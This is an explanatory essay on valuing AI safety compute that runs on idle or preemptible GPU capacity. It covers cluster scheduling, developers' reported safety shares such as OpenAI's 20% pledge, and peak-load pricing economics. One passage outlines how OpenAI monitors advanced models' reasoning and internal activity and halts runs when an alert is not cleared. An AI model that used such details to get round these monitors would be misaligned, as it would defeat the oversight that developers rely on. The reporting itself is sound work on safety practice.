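# How to value AI safety experiments run on spare or preemptible computing capacity

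## How gaps arise in an AI cluster and how safety jobs fill them

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models train and run them on clusters, which are large groups of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), linked by a fast network. Research on AI safety, the study of how models might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, needs the same chips. Safety researchers run thousands of test prompts through a model, train small models to see how a fault develops, and record a model's internal activity to work out how it reaches an answer. A developer can reserve chips for this work, or run it on idle chips and stop it when a more important job needs them.

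Interruptible work is hard to count when a developer reports its investment in safety. The developer could count the hours at almost nothing, because it had already paid for the chips and they would otherwise have stood idle. It could also count them at a full share of the cluster's cost, or at the value of the best use it gave up. The arguments for these methods come from the economics of pricing, management accounting and operations research (the mathematics of using limited resources well), and few people have applied them to AI safety. The choice of method depends largely on why the chips were idle, which depends on how clusters work.

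### What a scheduler does

Computing capacity is usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one chip available or in use for one hour. Chips sit in servers called nodes, commonly eight to a node, and a program called a scheduler assigns jobs to them. A researcher submits a job that requests, for example, 64 chips for ten hours, and the job waits in a queue until the scheduler can place it.

A job's place in the queue depends largely on its priority. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two clusters at Meta where each group of users has a maximum number of GPUs, and a job's priority depends on its project's allocation and the job's age, among other things. A job can run for at most seven days. After its first two hours, the scheduler may preempt it, meaning stop it to make room for another job.

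A large training job spreads one calculation over many chips that constantly exchange results, so it cannot start with only some of them. The scheduler has to allocate all the chips at once ("gang scheduling"), which almost always creates gaps. Suppose the next job in the queue needs 512 chips. At 2 p.m., 300 are free, and the other 212 will be free at 6 p.m. Without a further rule, the 300 chips sit idle for four hours.

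A further rule is backfill, which means running small or short jobs in the gap while the large job waits. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026), a study of data-centre power demand, describes a conservative version. The scheduler calculates the earliest time the job at the head of the queue could start, and lets later jobs run first only if they will finish before then. In the example, this allows a three-hour job on 200 chips to start at two o'clock, but not an eight-hour one.

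Preemptible jobs loosen this restriction because the scheduler may stop them whenever a higher-priority job needs their chips, so nobody has to predict when they will end. Poolside, a company that makes coding models, wrote its own scheduler for jobs that range from a single node to about 10,000 chips. According to Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), when an important job needs room, the scheduler stops the set of jobs whose interruption displaces the least work. Poolside's earlier scheduler could take tens of minutes to place a job, which could use up a half-hour gap before the job started. The current one takes less than a minute, and the company's "preemption-driven backfill" depends on that speed.

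Checkpointing lets a job resume after an interruption by saving its state at intervals to storage that remains available after the job stops. For a training run, the state includes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After an interruption, the job returns to the queue, loads the last checkpoint and repeats any work done since then. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) measured save times of 18 to 32 seconds and an average loading time of 33 minutes at a restart on a 504-GPU cluster.

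*No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Runway, which makes video-generation models, shares GPUs between teams. Teams have reserved queues, each with a fixed number of GPUs. A shared queue owns few GPUs but may borrow any that the owners are not using. In the paper's example, one team has 80 GPUs and uses 64, another has 40 and uses 24, and a third has 32 and uses none. That leaves 64 GPUs on which the shared queue can run "batch evaluations, experiments and other preemptible workloads". If the third team then wants its GPUs back, the software suspends the lowest-priority jobs in the shared queue. Among jobs of equal priority, it suspends those that have run for the shortest time first.

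The system has been compared to a garage with reserved spaces, where anyone may park in an empty space but the permit holder can have the car towed. After a preemption begins, the reserved job can take 20 to 30 minutes to start, because running jobs need time to shut down and one eviction can set off others. The owner of the reserved chips bears that delay, so lending them out has a small drawback even when everything works.

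Much safety testing is batch evaluation, which suits a shared queue. If an evaluation consists of 10,000 independent prompts and saves each answer as it arrives, an interruption loses only the prompts in progress. A safety experiment that trains a large model on hundreds of chips for a week is poorly suited to a shared queue. Kafonek and Dorsey do not single out safety work, and no AI developer has published how much of its safety research runs in gaps.

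### Why chips stand idle

A safety job can use some idle chips and not others.

A safety job cannot use broken nodes. Meta's clusters run health checks on every node every five minutes (Kokolis and colleagues). A node that fails a serious check leaves service immediately for repair, while milder faults wait until the current job has finished. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports 21 faults in three months on an 800-GPU cluster in Japan, 13 of them in the first month of full operation. Restarting the node fixed ten. Three needed replacement parts, which took days to weeks to arrive.

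Because one failed part can halt a job on thousands of chips, operators also keep some healthy nodes in reserve. *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler*, by the scheduling-software vendor SkyPilot, argues for using fewer than all the nodes in a modern 72-chip rack to improve reliability. A healthy spare could run a preemptible job, but planners usually treat spares as unavailable. Theoretical capacity is all the GPU-hours a cluster would supply if every chip worked all the time. Practical capacity is what remains after subtracting maintenance, failures and chips held as spares.

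Within practical capacity, some chips are free but stranded. Mamirov (2025), in *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling*, calls this node fragmentation. Free GPUs are scattered over many nodes, so a large job cannot start even though the total would be enough. For example, if eight nodes have two free chips each, a job that needs two whole nodes of eight cannot use any of the 16 free chips, but a small evaluation can. SkyPilot describes the same problem at the rack level, where a job that needs most of a rack cannot start because the free nodes are scattered.

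Gaps also arise when research pauses. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) say that experiments use chips less fully than final training runs do, partly because of waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging. Experiments and other exploratory work also account for most spending on research computing. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the smaller Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai in their most recent reported periods. Fixed allocations make the gaps worse. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, an October 2026 account by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) of its scheduler, reports that Ai2 had at one point given important projects exclusive use of blocks of GPUs.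 The blocks sat idle whenever their owners had no job ready, while other teams queued.

Customer demand follows a daily cycle. Runway's *Borrowing the Night* (2026) reports that demand peaks at about 9 a.m. US Eastern time and bottoms out at about 8 p.m., when it can be less than half the peak. As demand falls, Runway moves nodes from its customer-facing clusters to research. Each move takes 20 to 60 minutes, and research jobs on the borrowed nodes are preemptible so that Runway can return the nodes before morning. According to the Chinese developer DeepSeek's overview of its own service, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, all of its nodes serve customers at the daytime peak and some switch to research and training at night.

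Extra customer usage can also fill a trough in demand. For two weeks in March 2026, Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) doubled customers' usage limits outside a six-hour weekday peak. Operators also leave some slack deliberately, because waiting times climb steeply as a service approaches full load. By Runway's formula, going from 90% to 95% busy doubles the expected wait.

The last source of idle capacity is new hardware that is not yet operating, so no job can run on it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the equivalent of 16 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, compared with about 20 million sold. The difference comes from an assumed three-month lag between sale and operation, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the effect. Racks awaiting power or testing do not belong in a cluster's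 capacity for the month, even if their owner has already paid for them.

### Available, occupied and busy

Statements about how full a cluster is often confuse availability, occupancy and utilisation. Ai2 measures each separately. Availability is how often the hardware is healthy and ready for work. Occupancy is the fraction of available time that a job holds the chip. Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's capacity that the job uses while holding it. Ai2 places a fourth measure, impact, between occupancy and utilisation. Impact is how often the most valuable jobs get the chips.

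Ai2's history shows why occupancy alone is a poor guide. About 150 researchers share thousands of GPUs, and at any moment they are requesting two to three times as many as exist. Under the old scheduler, each team could protect jobs from preemption up to a limit and run preemptible jobs beyond it on idle GPUs. Researchers could not start debugging jobs quickly, so some kept GPUs at hand by running jobs that did nothing, which Ai2 calls squatting. Claiming high priority carried no penalty, and eventually every job that ran had claimed it.

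The replacement gives each project a budget of GPU time. A programme with 70% of the cluster might give half of that to one project, which then has a claim on 35% of the total however long the queues are elsewhere. A Korean-language summary, PyTorchKR's *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), adds that jobs have a guaranteed minimum running time and that requests that don't draw on a budget have no protection from preemption. During a 30-day trial, teams received 98% of the GPU time they were due, and the 90th-percentile wait for a debugging job fell from two hours to 30 seconds. Occupancy stayed at 98%, even though parking an empty job now used up the team's budget, which it had not done before. Fragmentation still delays large jobs, and Ai2 is investigating it.

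The gap between how long a chip is occupied and how long it is active can be just as wide for honest work. Konishi and colleagues counted a chip as occupied for as long as a job held it, and measured its activity separately. Median utilisation was 98.4% for jobs on 17 to 32 nodes, but 23.4% for jobs on one node and 17.7% for jobs on two. They attribute the low figures to tasks such as preparing data and evaluating models, where the GPU spends much of its time waiting for ordinary processors or storage. The type of work matters as well as the number of nodes. Google Cloud found that chips assigned to reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model alternates between producing attempts and learning from them, were active only about 40% of the time, and 70% when jobs took turns on the same hardware.

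If much of the safety work that runs in gaps consists of small evaluations, a GPU-hour in a gap may involve less computation than a GPU-hour of large-scale training. Schedulers nevertheless record how long GPUs are occupied, and the terms used for valuing gaps follow that convention. A reserved hour is a GPU-hour allocated to a job with a guaranteed claim on it. A gap hour is a GPU-hour that no reserved job was using and that a lower-priority job filled, regardless of how much of the chip's computing capacity it used.

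### Committed cost and added cost

Most of a cluster's costs are committed costs, which the developer must pay whether or not anyone uses the cluster. They include the chips, which the developer has bought or contracted for, as well as the building, the network and the staff. Running a job on a chip that would otherwise idle adds a much smaller cost, chiefly for the electricity used in computing and cooling beyond what the idle chip would need.

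A developer that rents chips on a large scale normally has to pay for them whether or not they are busy. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced an agreement to use all the capacity of one data centre, with more than 220,000 GPUs. A tenant can't drop rentals like these when a queue empties, as it could with chips rented by the hour. Runway likewise describes the unused part of its reservation as "already-paid-for". Where the rent includes power, an extra job may add nothing to the developer's bill.

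Whether a cost is committed or added depends on the period considered. A developer can hardly change how many chips it pays for over a month, but over several years it can let contracts lapse or order more chips.

### An example cluster

The table shows one month of figures for an invented cluster of roughly 1,400 chips. "Capability jobs" means everything that is not safety research, mainly building and improving models.

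| Invented example, one month | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Theoretical capacity | 1,000,000 GPU-hours |
| Maintenance, failures and spares | 100,000 GPU-hours |
| Practical capacity | 900,000 GPU-hours |
| Reserved capability jobs | 720,000 GPU-hours |
| Reserved safety jobs | 30,000 GPU-hours |
| Preemptible safety jobs (gap hours) | 50,000 GPU-hours |
| Unused capacity | 100,000 GPU-hours |
| Committed cost | $1,800,000 |
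| Extra electricity for running a chip instead of idling it | $0.10 per GPU-hour |

Reserved jobs leave 150,000 hours of practical capacity empty, and preemptible safety jobs fill a third of them, raising occupancy from 83% to 89%. In real clusters, all kinds of work can fill the gaps, as in Runway's shared queue, but this example uses only safety jobs to keep the arithmetic simple. The committed cost is realistic, since dividing it by the cluster's hours gives a figure within the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assumed for the Chinese developers' chips. The ten cents of electricity are included only under the marginal rule, which values a job at the extra spending it causes. Every other calculation uses the committed cost alone.

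Safety research used 80,000 GPU-hours in the month, 50,000 of which were gap hours. The developer now has to put a figure on its investment in safety. It knows what the cluster cost and how long each job ran, but it must still decide how much the gap hours were worth.

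## What AI developers report about safety compute

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures for the computing capacity, or compute, that they devote to safety. Most of these figures are safety shares, meaning safety compute divided by a stated total. A developer can calculate the share in GPU-hours or in money, and the total might cover research alone or everything the company runs. The developer also has to decide whether to include gap hours.

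### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company estimated that from July 13 to 20 safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development (R&D) compute and AI-driven R&D used about 12%.

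The denominator here is R&D compute, which excludes the compute used to answer customers' requests. If R&D used 60% of a company's compute, 6% of R&D compute would be 3.6% of the company's total compute.

EconoTimes gives no unit for the 6%, no list of the work that counted as safety, and no indication of whether the figure includes idle or preemptible hours. The unit matters because large developers use several makes and generations of chip, and an hour on a new chip can supply far more computation than an hour on an old one. The list matters because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, can make the model both safer and more useful to customers. The 6% and the 12% might also overlap, since AI agents can do safety research.

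A week is a short period for measuring work that runs in gaps. In the example cluster, safety jobs used 80,000 of the 800,000 GPU-hours occupied during the month, or 10%. If capability jobs filled every gap for one week while reserved safety jobs kept their usual pace, safety's share for that week would be 3.3%, even though nobody had cut the safety budget.

Anthropic chose compute as a measure because it considers the allocation of compute a sign of where a developer is concentrating its effort, and compute itself "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems so that they can monitor figures like these. An evaluator with the scheduler's logs could confirm how long each job ran, on which chips, and whether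 the scheduler could have stopped it, but could not determine from the logs how much an hour of spare capacity should count.

According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also cautioned against treating the share as a measure of effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training the most capable models. Twenty researchers studying the inner workings of a small model might use less compute in a year than one large training run uses in a day. The share therefore doesn't show how large the safety staff is, since a small staff running compute-heavy experiments can use more compute than a large staff running small ones.

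Even a small share of compute can cost a lot of money. Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023 (*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). That figure covers serving customers as well as research. Anthropic's IPO filing lists compute costs of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

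R&D compute therefore cost more than $4.4 billion over those six months, or more than $44 million per percentage point. If the July share of 6% had held throughout, it would have cost at least $267 million. This assumes that an hour of safety work costs as much as an hour of any other research, which is disputed when the safety work uses capacity that would otherwise sit idle.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

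OpenAI had made a much larger promise in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It said it would devote a fifth of the computing capacity it had "secured to date" to this work over the following four years.

The words "to date" tied the pledge to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not grow with the company. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold each year. If a developer's total compute grew at that rate, a fixed amount that started as 20% of the total would be 6.7% after one year and 2.2% after two. "Secured" was also vague, since it could include chips under contract but not yet installed.

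The period covered by the 20% caused more confusion. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation based on about six anonymous sources, reports that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the figure. One source listed several possible readings: 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year. Suppose the compute secured by July 2023 could supply 100 million GPU-hours a year. Over four years, the team would get 80 million GPU-hours under the first reading and 20 million under the second. Under the third, OpenAI could wait until mid-2026 to provide most of the compute without breaking its promise.

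The Superalignment team received far less than 20% under any of the yearly readings, and OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, or GPU capacity beyond their budget. Kahn's sources said senior staff routinely refused these requests too when they came from the Superalignment team. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. It disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

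Flex compute is the closest thing in this history to gap capacity, because it was outside the regular budget. Kahn does not report whether it came from idle chips or whether OpenAI could take it back at short notice. The refusals are consistent with a cluster so busy that any flex hour for safety would have displaced another team's job, but also with managers leaving chips idle in case something more important came up. An hour of flex compute would have been worth very different amounts in these two cases.

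Later in 2024, OpenAI described the pledge differently in a letter to US senators. It wrote that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to "AI safety over a multi-year period", that it was still upholding the commitment, and that the compute had always been meant for safety work across the company. The original announcement partly supports this last claim, because in it OpenAI directed the 20% to the problem of aligning superintelligence and said it expected many teams to contribute. But the letter widened the purpose from aligning superintelligence to AI safety in general, which could include protecting today's products from misuse, and replaced "four years" with a period of unstated length.

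In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an article about OpenAI in The New Yorker, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the Superalignment team or closely with it told them that the team actually received 1% to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Team members believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

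The 1% to 2% is not directly comparable with the promised 20%, because Farrow and Marantz's figure is a share of the company's compute, while the pledge was a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute had doubled since then, 2% of the new total would equal 4% of the old one, which is still far short of 20%. All of Kahn's sources said that the team never received anything close to 20% of the July 2023 amount.

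The age of the chips matters as much as the choice of total. Suppose a safety team has two of every hundred chips a company owns, and its chips are older, each doing a third as much work per hour as the others. The team has 2% of the chips but only about 0.7% of the computing power. A developer that counts GPU-hours without adjusting for chip type would report the team's share as 2%.

OpenAI's wording also leaves open whether preemptible hours could count toward the 20%, which for some clusters would determine whether the developer had kept its promise. In the example cluster, 20% of practical capacity is 180,000 GPU-hours a month. Reserved safety jobs take 30,000, and the gaps total 150,000, so the developer could reach exactly 20% by filling every gap with safety jobs, without taking any hours from capability work. Safety researchers would then have no guaranteed claim on five-sixths of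 their compute. Kahn's sources describe a team that could not get chips, and do not describe OpenAI trying anything like this.

### Monitoring that cannot wait for a gap

OpenAI has since published another 20% figure, which measures something different. In August 2026 it expanded monitoring of its most advanced models, which takes additional compute equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Inference means running a model to produce output, as distinct from adjusting its weights. The monitoring covers all training and evaluation in which models at or above the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools, and all inference with a model called Astra. OpenAI did not disclose what fraction of its total compute it monitors. If the monitored inference made up a tenth of the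 total, monitoring would add 2% to the total.

The system reads the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Other programs examine the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff cannot clear it in that time.

Monitoring needs chips whenever the monitored model is running. It can't wait until evening for customer demand to fall, and if a scheduler stopped the monitor to free its chips, the monitored model would have to stop too or run unmonitored. Monitoring also needs the most compute when the cluster is busiest and spare chips are hardest to find. It therefore needs reserved capacity, and a developer can value its hours in the same way as any other reserved work.

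It is less clear whether monitoring belongs in a safety share. It takes up compute that OpenAI could have used for other work, and the company has said it will not pass the cost on to customers. But a developer that ran twice as many risky training jobs would need about twice as much monitoring, so its safety share could go up even if it did no more safety research. Reporting monitoring and safety research as separate figures would avoid this.

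### Three things a safety share can measure

People who ask for a safety share may want to know how much money the developer spent on safety, how much other work it gave up, or how much computing its safety researchers got. A reserved hour on an ordinary chip usually adds to all three, because the developer pays for the chip, other teams can't use it, and the safety team gets an hour of work from it. A gap hour can add to one without adding as much to the others.

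If the developer in the example cancels all its preemptible safety jobs for a month, it saves $5,000, the extra electricity for 50,000 gap hours, and still owes the committed $1.8 million. Cancelling 50,000 reserved hours would save no more that month, since the cost of those chips is committed too. The two kinds of job affect spending differently when the developer next decides how many chips to order. It has to plan for reserved jobs, but it can ignore jobs that only ever use leftover capacity. If it does ignore them, the gap hours add only electricity to its spending, this year or later. If it ordered extra chips partly because safety jobs would use the quiet periods, those jobs account for some of the committed cost.

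A count of gap hours doesn't show whether a safety job displaced other work. If 200 GPUs are free for two hours and the only other job in the queue needs 512, a preemptible safety evaluation can use 400 GPU-hours without delaying anyone. If a product team also has an evaluation waiting that would fit on the 200 GPUs, and the safety evaluation runs first, the product team loses its turn. The scheduler records 400 gap hours in both cases. The second case may be common on clusters such as Ai2's, where requests far exceed the supply of GPUs.

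Economic models of safety compute tend to focus on what other work it displaces. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a developer that divides a committed stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Extra compute for safety has to come from customers or capability research, and Gan compares the two sources by how much service customers lose. Taking chips from customers reduces their service immediately, while taking them from capability research delays better models that customers would have used. Which loss is larger depends on how much customers would gain once the developer finished its capability research. An idle hour that no other job could have used doesn't fit this model, because using it for safety research takes nothing from customers or capability research.

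The **research input obtained** from gap hours depends on how much time a team loses to interruptions. For example, two safety teams might each receive 1,000 gap hours, as 100 chips for five separate two-hour periods. One team is running test prompts, which lose little when interrupted, so it can use nearly all 1,000 hours. The other is training a model and has to load its last checkpoint at the start of each period. If loading takes 33 minutes, the average measured on the 504-GPU cluster mentioned earlier, the training team spends 275 of its 1,000 hours loading. Both teams cost the developer about the same, and both may have displaced nothing, but the team running test prompts gets over a third more usable time.

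Reserved chips can also be a poor research input if they are old. An hour on the Superalignment team's old cluster presumably supplied less computation than an hour on OpenAI's newest chips, whether or not the work could be interrupted. The team might have gotten more from running an evaluation in a gap on a new chip. Working out what safety researchers had to work with requires knowing the type of chip and the hours lost to interruptions, but not what the developer paid.

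OpenAI's statements about its pledge contain no rule for valuing preemptible safety jobs, and EconoTimes' account of Anthropic's estimate does not mention one. Either company may have an unpublished internal rule. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), an outside paper, proposes audited disclosures that would list idle compute separately. It defines idle chips as those switched off or not in use, so a chip running a preemptible safety job would not be idle, and its hours would count in full as safety work.

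## The case for near-zero marginal cost

The lowest value a developer could defend for a gap hour is the money it spends because the job ran. Economists worked out the reasoning for power stations, which also stand partly idle for much of the day. Applied to preemptible safety jobs, the argument has four premises:

1. The developer owes the committed cost of the cluster whether or not the safety jobs run.
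2. The safety jobs stop whenever a reserved job needs their chips.
3. The reserved jobs therefore get the same hours as they would if the safety jobs did not exist.
4. The cost of a job is the spending the developer would avoid by not running it.

If all four hold, a preemptible safety job costs only what it adds to the month's spending. In the example cluster, 50,000 gap hours at $0.10 come to $5,000, which is less than 0.3% of the $1.8 million committed cost.

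The premise about committed cost is reliable over a month but weaker over several years. Reserved jobs lose nothing only if the scheduler can clear the chips quickly enough. The definition of cost in the last premise is a choice, and an accountant who charges every job for its share of practical capacity would reject it. The argument also assumes that no other job was waiting for the same chips.

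### What a gap job adds

Electricity is the easiest cost to count. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the example's ten cents would pay for one extra kilowatt for an hour.

Wear adds to the cost of an experiment only if running the chip makes the developer pay for a repair or replacement sooner. A developer that plans to replace its chips after a fixed number of years, whatever their condition, loses little by running them harder.

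Storing saved state usually costs little too. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a 100-gigabyte checkpoint costs $2 a month to keep. But a team that kept 500 of them would pay $1,000 a month, which is not trivial beside $5,000 of electricity.

Moving data can cost more than storing it. *High-Throughput Computing on High-Performance Platforms* (Oleynik, Panitkin and colleagues, 2017) describes how ATLAS, a physics experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, ran simulations on idle processors in Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Each simulation began by loading a large set of software libraries and scripts from a shared file system, which slowed that system down. The team moved the software to a separate read-only directory, cutting the time for these reads from 6,300 seconds in the worst case to about 225. Until then, the simulations were adding load to a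 file system that other jobs also used, so it was doubtful that higher-priority work lost nothing, even though the processors were idle.

ATLAS also needed new software to use Titan. Its usual system relied on each computing node contacting a central server to fetch work, and Titan's nodes had no outside network connection. The team adapted the system into a "broker" that copied input files from Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, checked Titan's scheduler for how many nodes were free and for how long, and submitted simulations to fit. Up to 20 brokers ran on four machines that Titan used for data transfer. In February 2017 the brokers used almost twice as many hours as in any earlier month, without any relevant change to their code. Oleynik and colleagues think the likely reason was an upgrade to the transfer machines, which suggests that the older machines had limited how much of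 Titan's idle capacity ATLAS could use.

Engineers' time is probably harder for an AI developer to ignore than wear or storage. If an engineer costs $30,000 a month and spends a quarter of their time keeping preemptible jobs running, that adds $7,500 a month, which is more than the electricity costs. Most of this work doesn't increase with each extra hour of computing, so its cost matters mainly when deciding whether to run safety jobs on spare capacity at all, and hardly when deciding whether to run any single job.

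The delay in handing chips back isn't negligible either. Suppose reserved jobs in the example cluster reclaim 400 chips 15 times in the month and wait 25 minutes each time, about as long as at Runway. They lose 2,500 GPU-hours, which cost the developer $5,000 at $2 per hour of practical capacity. A delay to an important training run could do more damage than that.

With these invented figures, electricity, engineering and delay cost a total of $17,500, or 35 cents per gap hour. That is three and a half times the cost of electricity alone, but less than 1% of the cluster's committed cost.

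### Peak-load pricing

Demand for electricity rises and falls through the day, and electricity is expensive to store. A power company therefore needs enough generating capacity for its busiest hour, and some of it stands idle the rest of the time. Joskow and Léautier's *Optimal Wholesale Pricing and Investment in Generation* credits the French economist Marcel Boiteux with formally working out, in 1949, who should pay for this capacity. Steiner's *Peak Loads and Efficient Pricing* (1957) solved a version of the problem with one busy period and one quiet one.

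When some power stations are idle, supplying one more unit of electricity takes only more fuel, so the off-peak price should equal the running cost. At the peak, all the stations are in use and the price has to rise until demand fits the capacity. The excess over running cost pays for the stations. Off-peak users don't contribute, because an additional station would make no difference to them. Joskow and Léautier compare this with a beach hotel on Cape Cod, where a room in winter costs little more than the cleaning and a room in summer costs far more.

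*Peak-Load Pricing and Investment Cost Recovery with Duration-Limited Storage* (Shen, Ilic and Parsons, 2026) gives an example with a four-hour peak every day. A "peaker" plant, which runs only in those hours, costs $100 per megawatt-hour to run and $120,000 a year to own for each megawatt of capacity. Spread over 1,460 peak hours a year, the ownership cost adds about $82 per megawatt-hour, so the peak price is about $182. The off-peak price is $20, about what it costs to run the "baseload" plant that runs all day.

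Off-peak prices can be even lower in other industries. A telephone company builds its network for business hours, and Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Peak Load Pricing* puts the marginal cost of off-peak use at close to zero. An idle hour on a cluster is more like a late-evening phone call than a megawatt-hour at night, because electricity is a small part of the cost of a GPU-hour.

An owner can charge low off-peak prices and still recover the investment. *On cost recovery in energy-only electricity markets under uncertainty*, by Anderson and Philpott, shows that prices based on short-run marginal cost can be expected to cover the whole investment, even when future demand is uncertain, provided the owner built the right amount of capacity in a competitive market. The owner recovers the investment in the hours when capacity runs short. By analogy, the reserved jobs in the example would bear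 the entire $1.8 million cost, and the gap jobs would bear $5,000.

The rule was also practical. According to Resources' *Time of Day Electricity Rates*, the French power system began charging large customers this way in the years after the Second World War, and American regulators started to follow in the 1970s.

Economists favour the rule because prices affect behaviour. Suppose a safety experiment is worth $1 per GPU-hour to the team that wants to run it. If the company bills the team $2, the team won't run the experiment and the chips stay idle. If it bills ten cents, the experiment goes ahead and the company gains 90 cents per GPU-hour. This is a strong reason not to bill a safety team for the full cost of gap hours, but a weaker reason to report those hours at ten cents, because a figure in an annual report doesn't determine whether a researcher submits a job.

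### When off-peak users need capacity of their own

Off-peak use can grow until no spare capacity is left. Economists call this the shifting peak, because charging all the capacity cost to one period can push enough users into the other period to make it the new peak.

A *Mock Midterm Examination* (2003) for a course on government regulation of industry gives a numerical example that is easy to extend. The peak and off-peak periods are equally long. Each unit of output costs $2 to run, and each unit of capacity costs $8. At a price of P dollars, peak users buy 100 − P units and off-peak users buy 90 − P. Under the simple rule, peak users pay for all the capacity and off-peak users pay only the running cost. Peak users therefore pay $10 and buy 90 units, so the company builds 90 units of capacity. Off-peak users pay $2 and buy 88 units. The rule works here because off-peak demand fits within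 the capacity built for peak users, with two units left idle.

Now suppose off-peak demand rises to 96 minus the price. At $2, off-peak users would want 94 units, but only 90 exist. Moving the whole capacity charge to them doesn't help, since they would then buy 86 while peak users, now paying $2, would want 98. The solution is to build 92 units and charge $8 at peak and $4 off-peak, so that both groups buy 92. Peak users then pay $6 towards each unit of capacity and off-peak users pay $2, which together cover the $8 capacity charge.

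Horsley and Wrobel (2005), in *A Practical Short-Run Approach to Market Equilibrium*, restate Boiteux's general condition, which covers both cases. With *r* as the cost of a unit of capacity, *w* as the running cost and *p* as the price in each period, the amount of capacity is right when

*r* = sum over all periods of max(*p* − *w*, 0).

Only periods that use all the capacity can have a price above the running cost. The extended example has two such periods, and 8 = 6 + 2. The textbook chapter *Peak-load Pricing* describes the same two outcomes: either one peak period bears the entire cost of capacity, or prices even out demand so that no single period is the peak.

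In the example cluster, reserved jobs leave 150,000 GPU-hours free and safety jobs use 50,000 of them, so some chips are still idle and the near-zero value holds. If safety researchers wanted 200,000 hours at ten cents each, demand would exceed the free hours, and preemptible jobs would have to bear some of the cost of the chips. A monthly total can hide shortages, because preemptible jobs might fill every chip on some nights and leave thousands of GPU-hours unused on others. A careful calculation would therefore apply the near-zero value only to hours when some usable chips stayed idle.

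Hours with spare chips may be scarce. Horsley and Wrobel consider several equal peaks "more of a rule than an exception". On a cluster as oversubscribed as Ai2's, a preemptible job would seldom run on a chip that nobody else wanted.

The simple rule also assumes that all capacity is alike. *Peak load pricing in the electric utility industry* finds that off-peak prices should almost always include some capacity cost when a utility uses several kinds of plant. In Shen and colleagues' example, each megawatt of baseload plant costs $120,000 a year more to own than a megawatt of peaker plant, and saves $80 for every hour it runs. It therefore has to run for 1,500 hours a year to repay the difference, but the peak lasts only 1,460. Off-peak users have to cover the remaining 40 hours' worth, which adds about 44 cents per megawatt-hour to the $20 running cost. The working paper *Peak Load Pricing*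 (1979) made different assumptions about running costs and concluded that off-peak users should rarely bear capacity costs.

Something similar could happen with chips. A developer that expects to run its chips day and night might pay extra for more power-efficient ones, and gap jobs would be part of the reason. The effect is probably small, because even at full use the electricity in the example costs far less than the chips.

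### Free hours at Google and on Titan

Google has used a version of this rule inside its own clusters. *Borg* (Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that assigns jobs to the company's machines and charges internal users by priority. Jobs in the lowest tier, the free tier, "incur no internal charges" and have no service guarantees. The next tier, for batch jobs, has low charges and also no guarantees. Users pay full price for production jobs, which include customer-facing services, and the system will evict lower-tier jobs to make sure production jobs get the machines they need.

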